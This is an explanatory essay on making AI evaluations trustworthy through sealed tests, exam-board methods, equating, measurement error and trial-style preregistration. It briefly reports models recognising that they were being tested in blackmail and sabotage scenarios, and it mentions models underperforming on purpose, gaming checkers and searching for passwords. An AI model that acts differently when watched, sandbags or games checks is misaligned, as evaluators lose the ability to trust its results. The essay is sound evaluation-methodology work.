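According to Anthropic documentation quoted by Willison (2025), the company withheld the full results of a set of tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 opportunities for blackmail and other serious crimes, because the model had often written that it was being tested. The set consisted of many variations on three scenarios, so Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised other tests without mentioning it. Writing another secret variation on the same scenarios would not have helped.

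A sealed evaluation might even make it easier for a model to recognize that it is being tested. The public syllabus in Cruz and Aji's proposed Olympiad would show developers what a test prompt looks like, and a model could learn to respond differently to prompts in that format.

How much it matters that a model recognizes a test depends on what the test measures. Knowing that a difficult mathematics problem is part of a test doesn't enable a model to solve it. But recognition can still affect the score on a capability test if the model holds back, tries harder, or identifies the benchmark and looks for the answers. Sealing the test helps with the last of these because the answers aren't published.

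Awareness of being tested is more likely to affect tests of conduct than tests of ability, because conduct tests measure what a model chooses to do. When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, the model mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo had only three days for the tests and did not consider low rates of misbehaviour in them substantial evidence about Astra's conduct either way. Keeping the scenarios secret from OpenAI would not have made those rates stronger evidence.

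### Tests drawn from real use

The most direct way to make a test look like real use is to base it on records of real use. The UK AI Security Institute has suggested taking prompts from users' conversations with AI systems. To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, removed the last step of each conversation and had Astra complete it. Another model simulated the software tools' responses, so Astra couldn't damage anything real.

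OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of the tasks when Astra completed them, and in 73 when its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. Among tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Awareness is therefore less likely to explain the whole improvement, although Astra may have recognised other tests without writing that down.

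The simulated tools could reveal to a model that it is being tested. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol each original alongside Astra's simulated version and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, when 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. That is fairly close, but Astra may be better than GPT-5.6 Sol at noticing mistakes in a simulation.

Conversations written by another model can also seem like tests. Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages of a real conversation with text from the model they were studying, but the original writer's identity still affected how test-like the conversation seemed.

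Privacy is another obstacle. Real conversations may contain medical details, passwords or a company's unpublished code, and removing these can leave gaps that make a conversation look artificial. OpenAI could use its own employees' work, but an independent evaluator usually has no comparable supply. If the developer provides conversations from its own service, the test items aren't secret from the developer. Conversations that users have made public may be in the model's training data. A hospital or law firm might have suitable records that no AI developer has seen, but the evaluator would need permission to use them.

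An evaluator could also copy Houston's method and send test items from an ordinary customer account, mixed in with real work, but the developer could then log every item. A secure enclave is meant to prevent such logging, but it carries no ordinary traffic to hide the items in. An evaluator may have to choose between keeping a test secret and disguising it. Secrecy probably matters more for a capability test, because a leaked answer can raise a score directly. For a test of conduct, it may be better to disguise the items and use them only once, since they are no longer secret afterwards.

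## What do sealed examinations for people show about secrecy, validity and pass marks?

Examination boards have to keep their questions secret and make a pass in March mean the same as a pass in October. They don't need to disguise the test, since nobody minds if candidates try harder because they know they are being examined. The boards behind the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which most doctors must pass before they can practise in the US, and the SAT, a university admissions test, have worked on these problems for decades. Both exams reuse questions, so a leak can do damage for much longer than it could in Cruz and Aji's Olympiad, where every question would be published after one event.

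### How examiners protect the questions

Boards write far more questions than any one candidate sees and assemble many versions of the exam, called forms, from this pool. Suppose thieves obtain 200 questions from a pool of 10,000, and each candidate gets 280 drawn at random. A candidate who bought the stolen questions would see only five or six of them on the exam. The SAT, which students now take on a computer, also makes the second half of each section easier or harder depending on how the student did on the first half, so students sitting next to each other may see different questions.

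Supervision in the exam room stops candidates from copying the questions or getting answers from outside. *From metal detectors to eyeglass checks, US exams confront AI cheating* (Han, 2026) describes the checks at Prometric, whose centres host the USMLE. Candidates pass a metal detector, turn out their pockets, raise their sleeves and trouser legs, and hand over their glasses for inspection. They repeat all of these checks after every break. The SAT is less strict. The College Board, which runs it, banned smart glasses in March 2026 but doesn't require every centre to inspect glasses or use metal detectors.

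There have been few public reports of cheating with smart glasses on major US exams. Han notes that this could mean the checks work or that nobody is catching the cheats. In South Korea, the top scorer in a national exam for tax accountants turned out to have used a miniature camera, a smartphone and AI.

Candidates can also remember questions and pass them on. The USMLE programme told medical schools in 2026 that such "item harvesting and sharing" was already a problem and would probably grow. Candidates can currently sit the exam on most working days, so someone who takes it on Monday can describe the questions to a friend who takes it on Thursday. The programme therefore plans to offer fewer test dates, to limit how long its questions are exposed. The Alliance for Academic Internal Medicine's *USMLE to Limit Testing Dates Starting in 2028* (2026) describes the original plan, which was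 to hold the exam's three parts on a total of 45 days a year. The programme has since postponed the change to January 2029. Fewer dates are less convenient for candidates, but they give the programme a chance to change the questions between sittings.

New questions need testing too. Both exams mix unscored trial questions in with the scored ones. Eight of the SAT's 98 questions are trial questions, and students can't tell which they are, so they have no reason to skip them. The board learns how hard each trial question is and whether strong candidates do better on it than weak ones. If strong candidates do worse, the official answer is probably wrong or the wording is ambiguous. This check might have caught many of the faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, such as tests that required a function name that wasn't in the problem description.

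If questions leak anyway, boards look for statistical signs that a candidate had seen them. One sign is getting 95% of the older questions right but only 55% of equally hard new ones. Another is correctly answering a long question in less time than it takes to read. Candidates who share many of the same wrong answers may have learned from the same faulty answer key.

Researchers also compare AI models' results on old and new questions. Truong and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones. If the two sets were equally hard, all ten successes would fall among the older problems by luck only about once in 185,000 times. The gap is therefore very unlikely to be luck, but the recent problems may have been harder.

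### Making different forms comparable

A board that uses many forms of an exam has to make sure that nobody fails because they got a harder one, so it adjusts scores for differences in difficulty, a process called equating.

Suppose the spring candidates average 70 out of 100 on form A, and the autumn candidates average 66 on form B. Either form B is harder or the autumn candidates are weaker. To find out which, the board gives both groups the same 20 extra questions, which don't count towards the score. If both groups average 14 out of 20 on these, the groups are about equally able. Form B must then be about 4 points harder, and a 66 on it is worth a 70 on form A.

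A leak of the shared questions would distort this calculation. Suppose they circulate over the summer, and the autumn group averages 16 on them instead of 14. The board would infer that the group was more able and expect it to score about 80 on form A, since 16 out of 20 is 10 percentage points higher than 14. Because the group scored 66 on form B, the board would conclude that form B was 14 points harder and add 14 points to every score. Even candidates who had never seen a leaked question would gain 10 undeserved points, which would in effect lower the pass mark by 10.

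Large programmes usually equate with item response theory, a family of statistical models that puts people and questions on one scale. In the simplest version,

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the candidate's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one who is a unit above it has a 73% chance. Once trial sittings have fixed b for every question in the pool, the board can estimate θ from any selection of questions.

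The LLM Olympiad has no such step, because each round would use new tasks. If the winner scored 80% in the first year and 75% in the second, nobody could tell from those figures whether models had got worse or the tasks had got harder.

### The Nepal scores

In January 2024 the USMLE programme announced that it had found a pattern of anomalous results associated with Nepal. It said that such patterns can indicate that candidates had seen secure questions in advance. It invalidated the scores of 832 medical graduates from Nepal, according to MDedge's *Judge Won’t Overturn Invalidated USMLE Scores*.

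The evidence was statistical. NBME's *United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) Policies and Procedures* (2024), written for the affected doctors by one of the exam's two sponsors, states that every flagged candidate had results so irregular that fewer than one candidate in 100 million would produce them in a normal sitting. At that threshold, screening 200,000 results would produce about 0.002 false alarms by chance.

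That is a strong reason to rule out luck, but it isn't the probability that a flagged doctor was innocent. Some doctors may have paid for a revision course without knowing that it contained stolen questions. Their scores would be just as invalid as a deliberate cheat's, because they would overstate what the doctors knew. The board can cancel a pass if it has good-faith doubts about whether the score is a valid measure of knowledge, and it handles misconduct charges separately. Similarly, an AI model's contaminated score is misleading even if the questions got into the training data by accident.

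Doctors could request reconsideration, appeal, or retake the exam for free on special dates. NBME would suspend doctors from the exams for three years if they failed the retake or did nothing, and a second failure after that meant a permanent ban. If they passed, their transcript would show the new result but permanently list the old one as "Score Not Available".

A retake on fresh questions tests a doctor's present knowledge better than any statistical pattern does, but it can't establish whether the doctor cheated the first time. In the two years since the original exam, a doctor who passed honestly might have forgotten the biochemistry, or one who cheated might have learned it.

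Latika Giri, one of the doctors, sued the board for discrimination. Her lawyer told MDedge that the policy denied employment to an entire nationality. In February 2024 Judge Christopher Cooper refused to restore the scores while the case went on, because he gave most weight to patient safety. He dismissed the suit in January 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025) reports that he found Giri and a second plaintiff, Swechha Shrestha, had given up their claims by signing release forms, and had not stated a valid discrimination claim anyway. So the court never had to decide whether any particular doctor had seen the questions.

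The discrimination complaint had some basis. An investigation that starts from one country will find cheats only there, and doctors elsewhere who bought the same questions may have kept their scores. An evaluator who checks only one developer's models for contamination would be unfair in the same way.

### What secrecy leaves unproved

Psychologists who study testing have spent most of a century on what an exam needs besides secret questions, and their current approach owes a lot to Michael Kane. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), he treats validity as a property of the argument that leads from a score to a decision, so a test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. For a licensing exam, the argument has four steps:

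1. Scoring: the marks correctly reflect how good the candidate's answers were.
2. Generalisation: the candidate would do about as well on other questions of the same kind.
3. Extrapolation: doing well on such questions goes with doing well at the bedside.
4. Decision: licensing people who score above the pass mark does more good than harm.

Each step needs its own evidence, and strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. Keeping the questions secret mostly supports generalisation, because a candidate who has memorised the test questions may fail on others. Secrecy doesn't support extrapolation, since a model could score 90% on a sealed set of short, tidy coding problems and still be of little use on a large, badly documented program.

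The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three US professional associations publish jointly, list the kinds of evidence that can support such an argument. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Kind of evidence | For a medical licensing exam | For a sealed coding test |
|---|---|---|
| Test content | Practising doctors confirm that the questions cover what new doctors need | Programmers confirm that the tasks resemble their work |
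| Response processes | Candidates reason from symptoms, and don't spot the longest option | The model fixes the fault, and doesn't write code that only satisfies the checker |
| Internal structure | Questions on the heart go together statistically | Debugging tasks rank models in much the same order |
| Relations to other variables | Higher scorers go on to treat patients better | Higher scorers need fewer corrections from customers |
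| Consequences of testing | The exam doesn't push schools to neglect bedside manner | Developers don't neglect security to win on speed |

The most important evidence on the SAT is in the fourth row. The College Board publishes the test's design but keeps its questions secret, and Truong and colleagues describe studies in which SAT scores predict students' university grades across demographic groups. This evidence is incomplete because universities reject many low scorers, and nobody sees what grades they would have got. Similarly, a company that buys only the highest-scoring AI models will never learn how the others would have done.

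AI benchmarks seldom have this much supporting evidence. Bean and colleagues found that only about half of 445 papers gave any evidence of validity, and just 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Their checklist for benchmark developers includes defining the ability to be measured before writing any tasks.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) argues that the evidence needed depends on the claim being made. Suppose a model does well on a mathematics benchmark. If the claim is only that it can solve similar problems, its score on a representative sample of them is nearly all the evidence needed. If the claim is that the model can reason, the evidence must also include quite different tasks that need reasoning, and some sign that the model didn't succeed by a shortcut. Developers and journalists often claim that a model can reason when they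 only have evidence that it can solve problems like those in the benchmark.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats construct validity as something to measure. One difficulty is that larger and newer models do better at almost everything, so scores on a law test and a chemistry test will rise together across models even if the tests have nothing else in common. A high correlation between two "reasoning" benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that either measures reasoning.

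### Errors near a pass mark

An exam used to make decisions needs a pass mark, and a common way to set one is the Angoff method. A panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates that candidate's chance of answering each question correctly. If the estimates for three questions are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the pass mark for those three is their sum, 2 out of 3. The result depends on the panel, but a panel of doctors who have trained hundreds of junior colleagues has a fair idea of what "only just competent" looks like.

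No exam measures ability perfectly, so some candidates will fall on the wrong side of the mark. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between a candidate's score and her true score, the average she would get over many equivalent forms:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely candidates' scores spread, and reliability runs from 0 (all chance) to 1 (no chance). With an SD of 20 and a reliability of 0.91, the standard error is 20 × √(1 − 0.91), or 6 points. If errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a wrong result depends on how far the true score is from the pass mark.

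| Distance of true score from pass mark | Chance of the wrong result |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 31% |
| 6 points | 16% |
| 12 points | 2% |

A reliability of 0.91 is good by the standards of most exams. But if true scores are normally distributed and the pass mark is 20 points below the average, an exam with that reliability will misclassify about 6% of candidates, and more than a fifth of those who fail will have true scores above the pass mark.

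Most of these people eventually pass by retaking the exam, but retakes also let through more candidates who should fail. A candidate whose true score is 6 points below the pass mark has a 16% chance of passing each time, and about a 50% chance of passing at least one of four equivalent forms if she learns nothing in between. A medical board can tolerate this to some extent because candidates do study between attempts. A frozen AI model doesn't, so allowing it four tries would just make the test easier.

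Someone who sets a threshold for AI models should decide which error is worse. For a hospital choosing software to tidy up its notes, rejecting a good model may do little more harm than accepting a mediocre one. A government testing whether a model can help to make a biological weapon would worry much more about clearing a dangerous model than about failing a safe one. Suppose it considers a true score of 50 dangerous, and the standard error is 6 points. If it cleared every model that scored below 50, a model with a true score of exactly 50 would have an even chance of being cleared. To cut that chance to 5%, it would have to clear only models that scored below about 40. More models with true scores below 50 would then fail, and the government would have to examine them further.

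The margin accounts only for chance. If a model underperforms on purpose, or the questions don't test the skill that matters, a score of 35 could be as misleading as one of 45.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

The formula for the standard error makes reliability look like a fixed property of a test, but it also depends on who takes the test:

reliability = 1 − (standard error of measurement)² / SD²

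The exam in the example has a reliability of 0.91 among candidates whose scores have an SD of 20. If only the best candidates took it, and their scores had an SD of 8, its reliability would be about 0.44, even though its error would still be 6 points.

This matters a great deal for AI, because benchmark papers often test everything from tiny models to the strongest available. With an SD of 20 points and a standard error of 2, the reliability is 0.99. A buyer choosing between the top five models, whose scores might have an SD of only 2.5, would be using a test with a reliability of 0.36. The standard error is more useful to that buyer than the reliability coefficient, since it doesn't shrink or grow just because weaker models joined the comparison. (It can still vary with ability, and a very easy or very hard test measures some models poorly.)

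Examiners also have far more candidates to learn from. Item response theory usually needs answers from hundreds of people to estimate the difficulty of a question, and a sealed event might attract 20 models. Many of those would be related models, which tend to make the same mistakes. As a rough illustration, take 20 models in four families of five, with a correlation of 0.75 between the answers within each family. A standard correction for clustered samples gives

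effective number = 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.75) = 5

For estimating the average difficulty of a question, these 20 models provide about as much information as five unrelated ones.

Testing questions on people can't establish how hard they are for a model, because a question that is hard for people may be easy for a model, and vice versa. Few doctors can recall the side effects of an obscure drug, but a model trained on the manufacturer's leaflet may do so easily. Zhang and colleagues checked with human solvers that their new arithmetic problems were no harder than the public ones, which was sensible but can't guarantee that the two sets were equally hard for models. The Angoff method has the same problem, since a panel of doctors has no comparable experience of an "only just competent" model. A model might diagnose rare diseases correctly and then get a simple dose wrong by a factor of ten, which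 few people who passed medical school would do.

It is also harder to try out new questions secretly on AI models than on people. A medical board can try a new question on thousands of real candidates, who will remember little of it. An AI evaluator that tries one on a closed model sends the full text to the developer, who may log it. The evaluator could instead use open-weight models on its own computers, but the results may not carry over to the stronger models the test is meant for.

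AI evaluators have a large advantage over examiners of people, because they can repeat a question without the test-taker remembering its earlier answers. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick's 1968 textbook *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* explains a true score with a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, in which an interviewer asks a Mr Brown the same question repeatedly and washes his brain after each answer so that he can't remember it. The true score is his average over these repetitions, which nobody can observe for a real person. Evaluators can run the experiment on a language model that has no memory between conversations, because each new conversation starts from the same state.

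Equating tests from different years could be simpler for AI models than for people, because an evaluator could keep a few open-weight models and run the same copies on each year's test. If their average fell from 70% to 65%, the new test would be about 5 points harder for those models, and the evaluator wouldn't need shared questions that might leak. The adjustment might not suit a very different model, so the evaluator would want several unrelated reference models. It would also have to keep the software and settings the same and make sure nobody had retrained the copies on the old questions.

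## What did trial registration change, and what would registering an AI evaluation add?

A medical board sees every candidate's result, but a developer that pays for several sealed tests of its own model may be free to publish only the best score. Drug companies had much the same freedom with clinical trials until medical journals began requiring them to publicly register each trial before it started.

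### What a registry entry fixes

Suppose a company runs four trials of a heart drug and only one shows a benefit. If it publishes only that one, doctors will overrate the drug. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guide to reporting trials, gives two problems as reasons for registration, unpublished trials and selective reporting within a trial. Selective reporting includes outcome switching, where investigators might plan to count heart attacks, find no difference and report chest pain instead. They might also try several analyses and report only the one that favours the drug, perhaps one that leaves out patients who missed a dose.

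Either kind of selection can produce a favorable result without much luck. If investigators measure 12 unrelated outcomes for a drug that does nothing, there is about a 26% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant benefit.

A registry entry is a dated public record of a trial's plan. It describes the treatment, the patients and the outcomes, and it identifies the primary outcome, which will be used to judge whether the treatment worked. Readers can compare the published article with the entry. If no article appears, they can still learn from the entry that somebody planned a trial.

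Registration was mostly voluntary until September 2004, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its journals would consider a trial only if the investigators had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The first deadline was 1 July 2005, according to *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*, and the editors said they would reject entries with blank or uninformative fields. Trials already under way had until September 2005. The registry had to be free to read and run by a non-profit organisation, and *The ICMJE and URM* notes that only ClinicalTrials.gov qualified at the time. The US government had opened it in 2000.

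Drug companies at first resisted registering trials because they feared extra work and harm to competition (Bhatt, 2008, *Registration of clinical trials*). But they wanted to publish their trials in the leading journals, so those journals' editors could enforce the registration rule.

### Did positive results become rarer?

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 trials published in 2000 or later had been registered before publication, and only two (8%) found such a benefit.

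The best reason to credit registration is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, they could have reported a benefit in between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%), which is close to the earlier rate.

This shows what switching could have done, but not how much of it happened before 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't establish cause. All the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin did find evidence against one rival explanation, that later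 trials used tougher comparisons. About the same share used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%).

Their tables contain two further reasons for caution. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so the investigators probably registered many of them partway through. Findings that treatment significantly reduced deaths from any cause also became rarer, from five of the earlier trials to at most one of the later trials. Investigators can't easily redefine death, so registration is a poor explanation for that fall, though the numbers are small enough that the fall could be due to chance.

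In psychology, some journals offer registered reports, where the journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that the results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 ordinary papers. A 96% success rate is hard to believe, because psychologists would need to be right almost every time and have samples large enough to show it.

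But the 52-point gap doesn't measure the effect of registration alone. Researchers choose the format, and they may prefer registered reports for testing ideas they doubt or repeating disputed experiments. The format also guarantees publication, so it removes journals' bias against negative results as well as limiting what researchers can change.

### Registration without enforcement

In autumn 2015, when the editors' rule was ten years old, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, spent six weeks checking all 67 new trials in five leading medical journals. They compared the outcomes in each report with those in the original protocol or registry entry, and counted openly declared changes as correct.

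The trial reports correctly presented only 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without declaring them as new. Some undeclared changes may be carelessness rather than attempts to mislead. But Goldacre and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies in which outcome switching favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials that researchers could check.

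They wrote correction letters about 58 of the 67 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. All five journals endorsed the reporting guidelines that the trials had broken, yet one suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it left the main results unchanged.

The registry entries and protocols made it possible to detect all this switching, but someone still had to check each trial, which took between one and seven hours. The journals had evidently not been doing these checks.

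### A sealed test with a hidden drawer

Sealing an evaluation hides the questions from the developer, while registering it commits the evaluator and the sponsor (whoever pays for the test) to a scoring method and to reporting the result.

Suppose a hospital will consider only AI models that have scored at least 80% on an independent sealed test of medical knowledge. A developer has a model that would average 75% on such tests. The developer hires ten evaluators, and each writes 200 new questions, keeps them secret and tests the frozen model once. The model has about a 6% chance of reaching 80% by luck on any one test, and about a 45% chance of doing so on at least one of the ten.

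The developer then publishes only the successful test. It can truthfully say that an independent evaluator ran the test, that nobody at the company had seen the questions and that the model took it once. This is the same trick as keeping only the best of many private variants on a leaderboard, except that here a single version of the model gets new questions each time. If the evaluators had to register each test, the hospital would find the other nine in the registry and could ask what happened to them.

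Outsiders currently have little chance of noticing missing results. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) found that leading developers' recent reports on their models contained very little information about whether the developers had run other benchmarks and left them out. Independent results are seldom available to make up for this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one source. Where more than one organisation had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.

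Evaluators have plenty of freedom in how they run a test too, even if they have no stake in the result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The study was run in 2,430 ways, varying choices such as the model, the prompt and how outliers were handled. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect. A researcher could report three well-chosen combinations as proof that the effect was robust.

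This can happen by accident. In a joint exercise, the US, UK and Singapore government institutes tested the same open model, Llama-3.1 405B, on the same school mathematics problems (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. When the institutes compared code, they found that the difference came from limits on answer length and from how the software read the answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

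Singapore might never have found the fault if it had worked alone. An evaluator who looks for bugs only when a score seems too low will tend to publish scores that are too high, even without meaning to deceive. The institutes suggested preregistration and an agreed way to report negative results to avoid such disagreements.

### Who preregisters AI evaluations?

The same network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, went further in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which describes preregistration as best practice. It recommends that evaluators agree on the experiments, and even on a draft of the report, before they start setting up the model for testing. Carro and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute already uses preregistration. But the practice is far from universal, and AI research venues did not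 require it in October 2025, according to *Reproducibility* (2025).

Carro and colleagues propose a six-stage protocol. The evaluator registers the plan after the third stage, before collecting any data, and explains every departure from it in the final report. The registration can be public or private. A private registration, filed with a review board or another trusted party, would suit a sealed test whose plan would reveal the questions.

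*IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether language models leave important things out of medical advice, had a registered plan to exclude empty answers. In the analysis, the researchers instead gave empty answers from one model, GPT-5.2, a high score for harmful omission. This is defensible, since a patient who gets no answer has missed something. The paper lists the change and reports that, under the original rule, five of the six models met the test for harmful omission and GPT-5.2 did not. Without the registered plan, a reader would have had no reason to suspect that GPT-5.2's result depended on this choice.

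A dishonest researcher can defeat ordinary preregistration by running the experiment first and registering the version that worked. This is a bigger worry in AI evaluations than in clinical trials, because a test on a public model may take only minutes. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest registering the plan and then running it on the next suitable model to be released. Because that model doesn't exist when the plan is registered, the researcher can't have tried the experiment on it first.

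To try this out, Thomas and colleagues set up two studies in which any positive finding had to be false. In one, language models looked for AI-written text in scientific peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models compared people's food diaries from consecutive days to see whether a diet programme had worked, although there had been no programme. They varied the prompts and settings in 11 ways and noted which ones produced a false finding. They registered their plan on 25 March 2026.

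The first eligible model after that date was Grok 4.20. Seven combinations of task and settings had produced a false finding on the previous model, and six of them did not produce one on Grok. Seven is a small sample, but the result was similar in a wider comparison across 20 models, where the method blocked about 73% of the false findings.

Their method is almost the reverse of a sealed evaluation, because the researcher commits to the questions before seeing the model. It can't help a buyer who wants to know about one existing model, but an evaluator who tests every major release could register each plan before the model comes out. If the model already exists but hasn't been released, the developer could check its own logs to see whether the evaluator had used it before the registration date.

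### A draft registry entry

The example below is for an invented test of how well a model fixes software bugs. It draws on Vaccaro's template, which covers exact prompts, model versions and a history of earlier trials. It also uses the checklist in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a study of how reliably language models work as measuring instruments.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
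| Sponsor and evaluator | The developer pays; an independent laboratory runs the test |
| Model version | Model X, snapshot of 4 January 2027, through the developer's endpoint; no changes until 22 January |
| Settings | Temperature (a control on randomness) 1.0; high reasoning effort; one hour per attempt |
| Harness | Version 2.3, with a code editor and terminal but no internet; hash of the code and prompts attached |
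| Items | 400 new software faults; hash of the sealed archive attached |
| Number of runs | Three separate attempts at each item, 1,200 in total, in one sitting from 18 to 20 January |
| Primary score | Average share of attempts that pass every check, with a 95% confidence interval |
| Secondary score | Share of items solved at least once in three attempts |
| Exclusions | Refusals and timeouts count as failures. A dropped connection allows one retry. Two programmers who haven't seen the scores review any item that seems faulty, and the report gives the score with and without the items they reject |
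| Stopping rule | Stop after 1,200 attempts, whatever the running score. If the endpoint is down for more than 24 hours, end the sitting and report it as incomplete |
| Earlier testing | Four prompts tried on 30 practice items with two other models; no earlier use of Model X |
| Changes to the plan | Dated, with reasons, beside the original text |
| Publication date | 1 March 2027, whatever the score; if the sponsor withdraws, the entry stays public and records the withdrawal |

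The hashes let the evaluator register the questions and prompts without revealing them, as in Cruz and Aji's Olympiad.

The evaluator needs to check some fields before filling them in. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* advises evaluators to find out whether a provider accepts, rejects or silently ignores each setting. If the provider ignores the temperature, the entry would record a setting that never applied. The paper's checklist also distinguishes between a model known only by its name, a fixed snapshot, and weights that the evaluator runs on its own machines. The evaluator can be sure what it tested only if it has its own copy of the weights.

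The rule on refusals matters because a choice of that kind greatly changed Claude Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond. The stopping rule matters most when an evaluator compares two models. If the models are equally good and the evaluator checks for a significant difference once, at the end, there is a 5% chance of finding one by luck. Checking five times along the way, and stopping as soon as a difference appears, raises that chance to about 14%.

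Evaluators can easily leave earlier testing out of a registration, because trying a few prompts feels like preparation. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) shows how to disclose it. Its registered plan stated that three of the training runs in one experiment had taken place before the plan was fixed and that ten more would follow, so readers can decide how much weight to give the first three.

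The publication date is probably the most useful field and the hardest to enforce. Medical editors could refuse to publish an unregistered trial, but a developer can post a score on its own website, and its contract with the evaluator may limit what the evaluator can publish. Large buyers could take over the editors' role by ignoring any score without a registration number. Somebody would also have to compare the reports with the entries, or differences between them might go unnoticed, much as they did in medicine in 2015.

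### Dangers that no plan foresaw

When a test costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, researchers can easily try hundreds of versions and report only one. Vaccaro convincingly argues this in reply to some researchers who see little point in registering such tests.

A more serious worry is that a fixed plan will stop evaluators from following up surprises. Suppose a tester is measuring how well a model repairs software and notices that the model has started searching the computer for passwords. The tester should investigate at once, even if this isn't in the plan. Vaccaro, like Carro and colleagues, answers that registration lets evaluators explore as much as they like, provided they label what they find as exploratory and explain any change to the plan.

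Whether a safety finding needs registration depends on what it is used to prove. If a tester tries 300 prompts and one of them gets working instructions for a dangerous weapon, that answer proves that the model can produce them, even if nobody registered the prompt. Waiting for a registered follow-up before warning the developer would be irresponsible. But the 1 in 300 rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would get such an answer, because the tester was hunting for it. An evaluator would need a planned sample of prompts to estimate that.

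A report that exploratory testing found nothing needs even more careful interpretation, because the result depends on what the testers tried and how long they looked (only three days in Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra). A log of the attempts would help readers judge such a result, and evaluators can register in advance how much time they will spend.

Registration takes time. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their full protocol does not suit very short deadlines or purely exploratory work, and that it adds little to routine tests with established methods. A table like the one above would take much less effort. An evaluator with only three days could fill in the primary score, the exclusions and the publication date on the first morning.

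Developers may also resist naming in advance a score that would count as dangerous, since they often prefer to weigh all the evidence together. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a study of how developers report tests related to chemical and biological weapons, suggests as a compromise that they publicly register examples of results that would indicate a substantially higher risk than expected, without committing to a fixed threshold. They could still decide that a worrying score had an innocent explanation, but they would have to explain why they had changed their minds.

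## How far can one run's score be off by chance?

The draft registry entry specified three attempts at each item and a 95% confidence interval. An evaluator needs both because a score depends on chance in the model's answers and in the choice of questions.

### Why a frozen model gives different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. When the temperature setting is 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

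Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from Thinking Machines Lab, reports that the company sent an open-weight model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

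The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums, so other users' requests can change the last digits of a calculation. This can change the model's choice of token only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but that is more likely to happen somewhere in a long answer, and a single changed token can alter everything after it.

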